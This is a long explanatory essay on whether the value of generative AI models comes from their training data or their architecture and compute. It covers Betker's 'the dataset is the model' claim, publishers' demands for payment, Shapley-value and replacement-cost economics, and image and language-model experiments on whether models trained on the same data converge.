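# Does a generative model's commercial value lie in its training data or its architecture?

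## The claim that the dataset is the real asset

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, uses generative models, as do the image generators that turn a typed description into a picture. Building such a model takes examples, engineering and a great deal of computing power. The firms that build them are now among the most valuable in the world, and since about 2023 people have argued over which of these inputs the value comes from. Some AI researchers hold that it comes from the examples, and that the model is little more than a way of compressing them. Many authors, publishers and news organisations agree, since the examples include their work, and conclude that they should receive a large share of the money.

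### How a generative model is made

Generative models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with adjustable settings. The U.S. Copyright Office explains them with school algebra in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). The expression ax + b is a structure. If a is 2 and b is 5, it becomes the function 2x + 5, and other values can give a different output for the same input. A neural network's architecture is its structure, which engineers choose before training. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. The weights are the numbers that fill in the structure, as 2 and 5 do here, and a modern network has billions of them.

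The weights start out random, so a new network produces nonsense. The training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this with the next batch of examples, many times over. For a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, so any text can serve as an example. The training data, or dataset, consists of the examples the builder has collected and filtered. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers.

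Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the London company Stability AI released in 2022, went through these steps unusually publicly. The non-profit group LAION first compiled a dataset called LAION-5B. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, describes it as a dataset of nearly six billion web addresses for images. According to the Copyright Office, LAION's developers began with about 50 billion pairs of images and captions and discarded some 90% of them, including images with very short captions, redundant images, and pairs whose captions did not seem to match the images. Stability AI narrowed the selection further and told the Office that its model had trained on two billion pairs.

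The architecture was a "latent diffusion" design, which works on a compressed version of each image. It was joined to a text encoder, a separate, previously trained network that converts captions into numbers. During training, the algorithm added random noise to a picture, and the network had to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. A network that can predict the noise can also remove it. To generate a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and a user's caption, then removes noise repeatedly.

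*Getty Images v Stability AI*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, describes how Stability AI rented machines from Amazon Web Services for training, which produced a file of weights. Stability AI published the architecture and code and let anyone download the weights, which makes Stable Diffusion an open-weight model. It also offered access through a website, DreamStudio, and through an API for other companies' software. Products like these usually include more than the weights. The Copyright Office lists user interfaces, filters that block objectionable output, and links to search engines.

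Developers commonly divide language model training into two stages. The network first learns from broad data in pretraining, the much larger stage. Post-training then uses smaller, carefully chosen datasets to make the model follow instructions or do particular tasks well.

Once training ends, the model can run without the dataset. This mattered when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London. As SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, Justice Joanna Smith found that the weights "are altered during training by exposure to Copyright Works" but that the finished model does not store those works. That fairly describes most of what weights hold, though models do memorise some of their training examples. The Copyright Office cites research finding that one language model had memorised at least 1% of a dataset of more than 200 million documents.

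### The claim from inside OpenAI

The best-known statement of the case for data is *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a short blog post dated 10 June 2023 (Betker, 2023). James Betker had worked at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained many generative models there, varying their designs and settings. Betker wrote that, given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, "pretty much every model" ended up at the same point. Image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. Generators that build a picture piece by piece also produced the same images as generators that start from noise.

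Betker's explanation was that models approximate their datasets far more closely than people suppose. They learn what a dog looks like, but also things nobody set out to teach, such as which photographs people tend to take and which words they commonly write. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is not determined by its architecture, the settings of the training run or the choice of optimizer (the part of the training algorithm that sets how far each weight moves): "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." On this view, the names ChatGPT, Bard and Claude refer to datasets rather than weights.

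The post contains no measurements. Betker drew on having watched many training runs, and later experiments have tested how far the convergence goes. People who quote the post tend to leave out its concession that everything other than the dataset is a means of efficiently delivering compute to the job of approximating that dataset. That efficiency is worth money. If two designs reached the same behaviour from the same data, one after $10 million of computing and the other after $100 million, Betker's claim would be true of both, but a firm would still pay a great deal to have the first.

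Betker's later work shows how much "the dataset" can include. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, addresses image generators' tendency to ignore words in detailed requests. The researchers suspected that the captions in the training data were to blame, so they trained a separate model to write long, descriptive ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI first trained three experimental generators, on human captions, short machine-written captions and detailed machine-written captions respectively, and then relabelled the dataset for its DALL-E 3 image generator. The detailed captions made models follow requests substantially better. This gain came from data, as one would expect from Betker's post, but OpenAI's own software wrote the captions, with no involvement from the photographers and illustrators who made the pictures.

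### Behaviour, quality and price

Betker's claim is about how one model's behaviour compares with another's. Later writers have used similar words to make two other claims, one about why models improve and one about who should be paid.

Forecasters usually divide progress in AI into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever growth in compute doesn't explain. In August 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large fraction of that remainder is really progress in data quality, and that architectures changed rather little between 2022 and 2024. Millidge based the argument on experience in the field and called it "theoretically just vibes". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise calls data "the real driver of progress" in *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

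Neither of them mainly means novels and newspapers. The data that Millidge credits closely matches the tasks on which people test models. Much of it is synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote it, and much of the rest comes from doctors, lawyers and other specialists whom AI companies pay to write questions and worked answers. Even if Millidge is right about data quality, publishers may not benefit.

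The content industries were the first to make the claim about price. In July 2023 the Authors Guild (2023), the largest American organisation of professional writers, sent the heads of six technology companies an open letter that more than 15,000 writers eventually signed. The Guild wrote that the companies' language models "owe their existence to our writings" and that without books "AI would be banal and extremely limited" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2023). It asked the companies to get writers' permission and pay them, both for training on their works and for using those works in what the models produce.

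Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and the book publisher HarperCollins, told an audience that a company that spends billions on infrastructure but not on content is making "a fundamental miscalculation", according to IBTimes UK's *Robert Thomson Blasts AI Companies for 'Stealing the News'*. Publishers Weekly's *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright* (2025) reports that he gave rough figures in August 2025, comparing the tens of billions going into data centres, chips and energy with a need to spend "tens of millions or more" on content, which is about a thousandth as much.

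In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training datasets of 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, again from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate a novel costs $150. Even so, every dataset would cost at least ten times as much as the training run that used it, and about 300 times as much for OpenAI's GPT-4. They offer this replacement cost as a guide to what builders owe the people who wrote the text. It does not predict what a builder would pay, because most of the text is already on the open web and no builder would commission trillions of words from scratch.

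A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of *The New York Times*, combined all three claims in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to news executives in Marseille on 1 June 2026. He named talent, compute, energy and data as the four ingredients of an AI model, and argued that companies pay for the first three but mostly take the data. Private investment in AI in the United States came to nearly $350 billion in 2025. From the reported size of licensing deals, Sulzberger estimated that less than half of 1% of that, or under $1.75 billion, was going to the people and companies whose work supplies the data.

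To support this he quoted Betker, identified only as an OpenAI engineer, as writing that the dataset alone determines "the success of models". Betker had written "model behavior". The change matters because success includes quality and sales, and Betker's post discusses neither. Two chatbots trained on the same text could behave identically, but one could make money because it had cheaper computing or a better-known name, while the other lost money.

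### The argument in four premises

Nobody has set out the full case in one place, but the pieces fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Models trained on the same data end up alike, whatever their architecture.
2. Gains in quality come mainly from better data.
3. The data cannot be removed or replaced without losing what makes the model valuable.
4. Designs are public while builders hold their datasets back, so a model without its dataset is worth little.

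Therefore content owners can claim a large share of the value.

The first premise, Betker's claim about behaviour, and the second, Millidge's claim about quality, do not establish anything about price, even together. Text could govern everything a model does and still be cheap, if there is plenty of it and many people are willing to supply it. The third premise, if true, would make text expensive, but its plausibility depends largely on how much data one has in mind. The Authors Guild's letter refers to millions of books, articles and poems, and a language model could hardly exist without any human writing to learn from. A licensing contract, however, covers one newspaper's archive or one publisher's list. Patel agrees that data is important but raises a separate difficulty, which is that competitors can obtain much of it by distillation, that is, by training their own models on the answers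 that a stronger model gives to paying customers.

The fourth premise's claim about secrecy is easy to support. Meta lets anyone read the code for its Llama models and, as the Copyright Office notes, has described the architecture of Llama 3 as "relatively standard". In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of a model trained on 45 trillion tokens, along with a document about the training data. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such releases closely, found "almost nothing of interest" in that document. The premise's other claim, that the model is worth little without the dataset, is much less obvious. It is plainly true of an architecture with random weights, but the weights of a finished model already contain what training extracted from the data, and people use open-weight models without seeing the dataset. The Copyright Office observes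 that developers are most likely to treat the weights as proprietary, which suggests that the weights have considerable value of their own.

The conclusion about content owners also doesn't fully follow from premises about datasets. LAION chose and filtered the images that Stable Diffusion learned from, and OpenAI produced the captions for DALL-E 3. If the value lies in the dataset, whoever assembled it also has a claim to that value, and that is often the model builder.

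### Who gains from each answer

Publishers, authors, record companies and picture agencies gain in licence negotiations and in court if people accept the argument. Copyright owners had filed close to 50 US federal lawsuits against AI companies by August 2025, according to a count by the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, reported in Axios' *What does AI owe YOU?* Sulzberger's newspaper is a party to some of these lawsuits and has spent more than $20 million on them. Hertsgaard, who admired the speech, acknowledged in *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?* (2026) that news executives have a commercial interest in its message.

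Companies that produce data to order stand to gain too, perhaps more than publishers do. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue cites Betker's post and argues that because every AI company can buy the same chips, exclusive data will become the "moat" that protects a company from its rivals. DePue puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Much of that money would go to firms such as Mercor, which recruits experts to write training material, and to owners of private records that never appeared on the web.

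Model builders gain from the opposite view, that the value lies in engineering and compute, since it leaves them owing little to the people whose work they used. President Trump gave them a practical argument in July 2025, saying that AI companies could not negotiate thousands of contracts for everything used to train their systems and that trying would let China take the lead. Yet builders have sometimes stressed their own dependence on data. OpenAI has said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", a line that Sulzberger quoted back at the company. The two positions are compatible because a builder can need copyrighted work in general without needing any one owner's work. When negotiating a single licence, the builder will point out that it can do without that owner's work.

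## What it means to say that value comes from the data

A dataset and a training method are what economists call complements, because each is worth more when the other is present. Neither is worth much alone, since trillions of words on a hard drive cannot answer a question, and neither can an untrained network. It may therefore make no sense to ask which of the two gives a finished model its value.

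Economists once had a similar argument about industry. Some held that nature contributes more than labour in certain trades and less in others. John Stuart Mill thought this confused. When a result needs both, he wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy*, dividing the credit is like asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty.

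The narrower question of which input is more worth increasing does have an answer. In Mill's example, raising the five to six increases the product from thirty to thirty-six, while raising the six to seven gives only thirty-five, so someone who could raise just one of the numbers would choose the five. A builder deciding whether to spend the next million dollars on data or on compute faces a similar choice. These two inputs are also less rigidly paired than scissor blades. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, note that a builder can partly substitute compute for data by generating synthetic text, though this does not replace all the variety of real material.

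### Splitting 100 between a builder and a dataset

An input's marginal contribution is the value lost when that input is removed and everything else stays. Suppose a builder who trains only on public-domain text earns 10, a copyrighted dataset earns its owner 0 without a builder, and the two together earn 100. Removing the dataset loses 90, and removing the builder loses 100. Both figures are correct, but they add up to more than the 100 there is to share, because the 90 that needs both parties is counted twice. Each side can therefore truthfully say that nearly all the value disappears without it.

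In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is a contributor's average credit over every possible order of arrival. With two contributors there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Builder adds | Dataset adds |
|---|---|---|
| Builder, then dataset | 10 | 90 |
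| Dataset, then builder | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 | 45 |

The builder gets 55 and the dataset's owner 45. In effect, each side keeps what it could earn alone, and they split the rest equally. If the builder could earn *b* alone, the dataset's owner would get (100 − *b*)/2. A builder who could earn 60 from public-domain text would owe only 20, and one who could earn 95 would owe 2.5. Even a builder who could earn nothing without the dataset would owe only 50, because the dataset earns nothing without a builder either.

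Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that Shapley's averaging rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount to every group must get equal shares, and a contributor who adds nothing must get nothing. Finally, each contributor's share from two ventures combined must equal the sum of their shares from each, a condition that has more to do with mathematical convenience than with fairness.

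Economists usually treat the Shapley value as a standard of fairness, not a forecast. To predict an outcome, they often look for the core, which is the set of splits that no party or group could improve on by walking away. In the example, the builder must get at least 10 and the owner at least 0, so the owner could end up with anything from 0 to 90. The Shapley value is a forecast only under particular negotiating rules. In the simplest version of one procedure that Serrano describes, a randomly chosen party makes an offer and leaves with nothing if the other refuses. The builder would offer the owner 0, which is all the owner could get alone, and keep 100. The owner would offer the builder 10 and keep 90. On average, the builder gets 55 and the owner 45, but few licensing negotiations work this way.

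Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, tried to use the Shapley value to set royalties. Nobody knows what a model trained on only part of the data would have earned, so they estimated how likely that model would be to produce the same output as the full one. They took a small language model trained on general web text and trained it further on different combinations of five sources. When the output was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts earned the largest share, and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value. For mathematics problems, only Wikipedia was clearly useful. A source's value therefore depends on what customers ask for, and royalties would have to be based on actual use.

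Their method requires training a separate model for each combination of sources, so they expect it to work best with a handful of owners. They prefer the Shapley value to marginal contribution because it handles duplicates better. If two owners hold nearly identical archives, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both have a marginal contribution near zero even if the model badly needs one of them. The Shapley value still gives both a share, though a builder bargaining with those owners separately might pay each very little.

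A source's size doesn't determine its share either. Serrano describes a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5, and three more have one each. Any two of the three largest parties form a majority, so the party with 5 seats has the same Shapley value as a party with 46. By the same logic, a publisher that supplies 1% of a dataset's words may deserve much more or much less than 1% of the proceeds.

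### Four measures of a dataset's worth

People who say that a dataset is valuable may mean any of four quantities. Suppose the figures above are in millions of dollars, and a publisher owns an archive of engineering manuals that raises a builder's earnings from $10 million to $100 million. A rival publisher sells an equally good archive for $20 million. Preparing and delivering the files costs each publisher $2 million.

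| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | Producing an equally useful dataset again | $300 million, say, to rewrite the manuals |
| Marginal contribution | Value lost without this dataset, all else unchanged | $90 million |
| Market price | What a buyer actually pays | At most $20 million |
| Scarcity profit | Price minus the cost of supplying the data | At most $18 million |

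The publisher cannot charge $90 million, because the builder would buy from the rival. If ten more publishers offered equivalent archives, competition could push the price towards $2 million and the scarcity profit towards zero. The manuals would still be just as useful to an engineer and just as expensive to write.

Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys scarcely anything, while a diamond has little use and buys a great deal (quoted in Tsang, *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond "Paradox"*). Later economists explained this by looking at the value of the next unit instead of the whole supply. People would give everything they own for their only water, but where there is plenty, one more bucket matters little. Similarly, knowing that a language model needs human writing in general isn't enough to work out what one more archive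 is worth to a builder that already has trillions of words.

Mill made a related point about land. He argued that land has a price only because there is a limited amount of it, and that manufacturers would pay for air too if someone could fence it off. He was answering French economists of the eighteenth century, who saw that farmers paid rent for land while manufacturers paid nothing for air or heat, and concluded that nature must contribute more to farming. Those economists inferred a large contribution from a high price. Content owners argue in the other direction, that their writing should cost a great deal because it contributes a great deal, and Mill's reply applies to them too.

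Mill allowed one exception, which helps the content owners. A plentiful thing can still have a price if it is open to "artificial monopoly". Copyright is such a monopoly, since it lets an owner charge for text that anyone could copy for almost nothing. But even if the law treats training as infringement, and a builder therefore needs permission to copy one publisher's manuals, the builder can buy another publisher's instead, which limits what the first can charge.

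### What it would cost to write the data again

The most striking figures in this debate measure replacement cost. Kandpal and Raffel considered valuing a dataset by its market price, by the benefits it brings or by the cost of producing it, and chose production cost. At the typing speed and minimum wage they assumed, text costs about $2.14 per thousand words to write, or $2.1 billion per trillion. A blog post costs $4 at this rate and a textbook $642.

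They compared the dataset costs with published estimates of training costs, which cover chips, energy and, for some models, research staff's salaries. Across the 64 models, the datasets generally cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was about 6,000. Several recent datasets came to more than $10 billion each. The researchers also compared dataset costs with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train such models. The dataset would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue at eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue at three.

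These ratios are less informative about data than they look, because training cost is the denominator. If a developer trains on the same text at a tenth of the cost, the ratio becomes ten times larger. The high figure for DeepSeek-V3 may reflect cheap training more than unusually valuable data.

Kandpal and Raffel also define replacement cost as the cost of recreating an "equally useful" dataset, but they price an equal number of words. Good text costs far more than they assume, as they admit. The 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 at their rate, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. But a builder that had to pay for every word would buy far fewer of them. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which training on the same text four times reduced a model's quality only slightly, which suggests that a builder might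 manage with roughly a quarter of the words. The true replacement cost could therefore be well above or well below their estimate.

Even an exact figure would not settle what a builder should pay. If "should" means what a sensible buyer would agree to, the cost of replacing the data and the earnings the builder expects from it each set a maximum price, but neither sets a minimum. A sensible buyer would not pay more for an existing dataset than it would cost to make an equally good one. A company whose dataset would cost more than its annual revenue would probably train on less text or give up.

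If "should" means what is fair, the cost of writing is still an odd basis for the amount. Subscribers and advertisers have already paid for many newspaper articles, and many forum users never expected payment for their posts. Several builders also use the same text. If ten of them each paid the full cost of writing it, the writers would recover that cost ten times.

Kandpal and Raffel themselves discuss an objection to any payment for training data. The objection is that a software engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post, and gets promoted for it, does not owe the blogger a share of the raise. A weakness of this comparison is that a language model can compete with the people whose writing it learned from, while one engineer does not take away the blog's readers. That seems a good reason to compensate them, but then the amount should depend on how much business they lose,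 which has little to do with how long the text took to type.

Payment may not protect writers' audiences either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells AI-generated content alongside the work of two human creators, one better than the other, whose work also trains the AI. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to leave both creators enough customers to keep them on the platform. If it shares AI revenue with them, it can take those customers and still keep the data. When the AI's work becomes as good as the better creator's, the AI serves the whole market and both creators remain only as suppliers of training data. This theoretical result covers one platform, but it suggests that writers who want readers as well as income need more than a royalty in their contracts.

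### Selling the same data many times

The cost of writing must be spread over many users because data is non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Every company can train its model on the same million labelled images at the same time. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which are gone once someone has used them.

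Competition helps to explain Sulzberger's complaint that AI companies pay for everything except the data. An engineer's afternoon or an hour on a chip can serve only one company at a time, so companies must outbid each other for it. Text on the open web is still there after someone copies it, so a company could get it without outbidding anyone, though that doesn't make the copying fair.

The usual account of how competition sets a price also does not fit non-rival goods such as data. Jones and Tonetti had hoped to include a perfectly competitive market for data in their model but could not, because a trader who can buy and resell a dataset at the going rate will want to buy one copy and sell it an unlimited number of times. They instead assumed a single reseller, which the threat of new competitors keeps from making any profit. The reseller buys the data once and sells it to every firm, so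 the original seller receives the total that the firms pay. If 20 builders pay $1 million each for an archive, its owner gets $20 million. The owner can therefore earn a good income from a low price per buyer, provided that several builders want the archive and cannot simply copy it.

Their model concerns records that consumers generate, such as driving data, and doesn't directly cover novels or news, but one of its results carries over fairly well. Firms in the model may hoard their data because selling it makes a competitor more likely to replace them. A newspaper has a similar reason to hesitate over licensing its archive to a chatbot that answers readers' questions. The newspaper keeps every article after the sale but may lose subscribers, so a sensible price must at least cover that loss.

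A company that buys access to an archive loses its advantage when a second company uses the same archive, even though the archive itself is undamaged. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that exclusive access costs more and that a dataset's value falls as more companies obtain it. They also note that it is difficult to agree on any price, since a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible.

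### Why "data" is not one asset

So far we have treated "the dataset" as a single thing with a single owner, which keeps the arithmetic simple but hides much of the disagreement. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish five units that people trade: the token, the single record, the dataset, the corpus made of many datasets, and the continuous stream. Prices for different units are hard to compare, and range from €0.30 for a music track to more than $250 million for five years of News Corp's journalism. The same data can also be worth different amounts to different buyers. A collection of medical papers could greatly improve a model trained on web pages but add little to one already trained on a similar collection.

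The source of the data also determines who can ask for payment. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) sorts AI companies' data into four categories: what they collect from their own products and users, what they license, what they take from the public web, and what their models generate. Publishers have a claim to much of the licensed and web material. The AI companies control the records of searches, clicks and chatbot conversations, so any value from those records already belongs largely to them.

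Radsch, who directs the journalism centre at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues that counting datasets misses a growing source of power. A company with a popular product can keep collecting new data from its users and can influence the terms on which others supply theirs. Radsch's main example is Google. A publisher that refuses to let Google use its articles for AI features risks losing its place in the search results that bring it readers. Google's control of search therefore weakens publishers' bargaining position, however useful their articles are for training.

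## Do models trained on the same data become the same model?

Betker claimed that models end up alike if they have enough weights and training time. Betker's first example compared image generators with different architectures. The second compared diffusion models, which start from noise, with generators that build a picture piece by piece. Researchers have run controlled versions of the first comparison, and others have run a looser test on text.

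Researchers judge whether two models are the same by comparing what they do, because networks with different architectures have no matching weights to compare. The strict test is whether two models give the same output for the same input. A looser test is whether they do equally well on a range of tasks, which they could do with quite different answers. Most of the evidence on images comes from the strict test, and most of the evidence on text comes from the looser one.

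### Seven image generators and one noise pattern

A diffusion model normally starts each request from fresh noise, so even a single model produces a different picture every time. But a researcher can give several models the same noise pattern. If the noise-removal procedure adds no randomness, each model turns that pattern into exactly one picture, and any differences between the pictures come from the models.

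In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven popular diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels across. Most of the models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, while one was a transformer. The models also differed in how they were trained and how noise was added to the photographs. The researchers gave each model the same 10,000 noise patterns and compared the resulting pictures using software for detecting copied images. Their reproducibility score is the share of picture pairs with a similarity above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Even the two least similar models had a reproducibility score of 0.7.

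This strongly supports Betker's first example, although "the same images" is a slight exaggeration, since about three in ten pairs from those two models fell short of the threshold. The researchers also report agreement among five models trained on ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, but they lowered the threshold to 0.4 for that comparison.

The models agreed for different reasons depending on how much data they had. A large network with few training images memorises them, and the best possible solution to its training task has an exact formula. Given a noisy picture, the best estimate of the clean one is an average of all the training images, each weighted by how likely it is that adding noise to it would have produced the noisy picture. As the noise shrinks, one training image gets nearly all the weight, and generation ends by reproducing it. Zhang and colleagues found that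 networks with little data came very close to this formula. They call this the memorization regime. Models in it agree because the same noise leads them all to the same training image.

With more data, a network of the same size can no longer memorise everything, and agreement between models falls. Agreement rises again as the data grows further, but now the models generate new pictures. The researchers call this the generalization regime, and people normally use diffusion models in this regime. Agreement is more surprising here because models that followed the formula would still copy their training images, and these models don't.

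Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the models have all learned the underlying distribution, the overall pattern of which pictures are common and which are rare. The training set is only a sample from that distribution. To test this with a known distribution, they generated a large set of pictures with one model and trained a second model on them, so the first model's output was the true distribution the second had to learn. Given the same noise, the two models had a reproducibility score of 0.80.

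Other kinds of image generator do not show the effect. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress pictures into short lists of numbers and expand them again. Both make new pictures from random numbers, but when Zhang and colleagues gave the same numbers to two GANs, or to two VAEs, the two models' pictures did not match. The researchers concluded that these models fail to capture the distribution properly.

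*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) gives an explanation that seems more convincing. The random numbers that go into a GAN have no fixed meaning. If we rotate the space of inputs, the GAN still produces the same pictures in the same proportions, but each picture comes from a different set of numbers. Two GANs could therefore learn the same distribution and still fail the test. A diffusion model's inputs can't be reassigned in this way, because the data fixes the direction in which the model should adjust each noisy picture.

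Betker's second example is harder to check because a generator that builds a picture piece by piece makes a random choice at every step, so it has no single noise pattern to share with a diffusion model. The two kinds of generator may well produce similar pictures overall, as Betker claims, but the same-noise experiments can't confirm it.

Agreement also weakens when models perform a task they weren't trained for. Zhang and colleagues had their CIFAR-10 models fill in missing parts of photographs. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two groups dropped notably. One explanation they suggest is that the half-finished pictures in this task look unlike anything the models saw in training. If so, the dataset largely determines how a model behaves on familiar kinds of images, while the architecture has more influence on unfamiliar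 ones.

### How architecture shapes a picture

A diffusion model that learned its training task perfectly could only copy its training images, so every original picture must come from a failure to learn the task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) make this point in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* and show that the architecture largely determines the kind of failure.

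They studied convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it and apply the same calculation everywhere in the image. They worked out the best solution available to a network with these two restrictions. Such a network can't copy a whole training image, because no pixel depends on distant pixels. Instead, each small patch of the picture moves towards a patch from some training image, and distant patches may come from different images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

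Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner would generate only those two. A network that processes only three-by-three neighbourhoods can generate an enormous number of black-and-white patterns, as long as each pixel matches the majority colour in its neighbourhood. The network can combine patches from the dataset into new images because it is restricted to these small neighbourhoods.

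Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by predicting individual pictures. They gave the same noise to their equations and to trained networks, using four simple image collections. In the typical picture, the best-fitting version of the theory accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation between pixels. It also predicted some of the mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which can occur because one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

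Different architectures produced different pictures from the same data. On celebrity faces, a U-Net gave more clearly structured results than a ResNet, another convolutional design. This ResNet could use information from an area of at most 17 by 17 pixels of each 32 by 32 image at a time. The U-Net could use the whole image, and so could infer each pixel's position in the face. Kamb and Ganguli also examined a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly. It often produced a recognisable object where there would otherwise have been a mosaic, and the theory's typical fit fell to 77%.

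Much smaller changes in architecture can also affect what a model produces. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 celebrity photographs and gave them the same noise. The usual version, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrank it four times mostly copied the training photographs, and one that shrank it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, which limits how much information the network can carry, made the faces blurry. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works only if the built-in tendencies of its architecture suit the data.

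These results contradict the claim that behaviour depends on the dataset and "nothing else". They are weaker evidence against the claim that large models converge after long training on plenty of data, because 1,000 photographs is a very small training set. Networks trained by Wang and colleagues largely reproduced their training images when given 1,000 or fewer, and generated new ones when given 3,000 or more. Exactly where the change happened depended on the network's capacity. One design may still be memorising near that point while another has begun to generalise, so architecture should make an unusually large difference there.

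The ResNet is a better counterexample. Training it on more photographs wouldn't widen its view beyond 17 pixels, and adding weights would help only if they widened that view. Betker's two conditions therefore need a third, that the architecture can represent the patterns in the data. Most designs in commercial use presumably meet it, since engineers abandon the ones that don't. But this means Zhang and colleagues' seven popular models had already been selected for working well. Their agreement shows only that successful designs converge, not that architecture doesn't matter.

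### Two language models and three datasets

Chatbots also choose each token partly at random, so researchers who compare language models usually look at loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that came next. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on test questions, and which training choices change that relationship.

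The researchers trained two very different designs: a version of Llama with 417 million weights and a version of Mamba with 420 million. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token directly with earlier ones, whereas Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. They trained each design separately on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu, web pages filtered for educational content; C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the general web; and an uncopyrighted version of The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Together with models that others had published, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

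Each checkpoint becomes one point on a graph. Its horizontal position is the loss on ordinary text, and its vertical position is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Both losses usually fall as training continues, so the points trace out a line, which the researchers call a loss-to-loss curve. They found that it generally follows the formula

*y* = *K*(*x* − *a*)^*k* + *b*

where *x* is the loss on ordinary text and *y* the loss on the questions. The constants *a* and *b* are the lowest losses that models trained on that dataset could ever reach on each, and *K* and *k* set the shape of the curve. If two designs share a curve, then whenever they predict ordinary text equally well, they also do about equally well on the questions.

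Changing the dataset moved the curve a long way, while switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba barely moved it. Changing the model's size, the length of text it read at once or the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) had almost no effect, and changing how text is cut into tokens usually had only a small one. The table compares pairs of models after each had read about 8 billion tokens. MMLU, in the last column, is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and lower figures are better throughout.

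| Training data | Design | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on test questions | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The models trained on The Pile predicted ordinary text best but did much worse on test questions than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, changing the model's design changed the loss by at most 0.29, while switching from FineWeb-Edu to either of the other datasets raised it by more than 2.

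The two designs had close but not identical losses. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a loss of 5.73 on a set of easy science questions, compared with 5.27 for Mamba. Models with similar losses could still behave differently, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether these models work alike. The models were also small. On a harder set of science questions, one of the Mamba models whose curves they plotted never did better than chance, so its loss there is weak evidence about models that can answer such questions.

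A later study, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), varied the architecture much more freely by randomising it. It reports that models trained on the same mixture of text to the same loss still had similar abilities across a wide variety of tasks.

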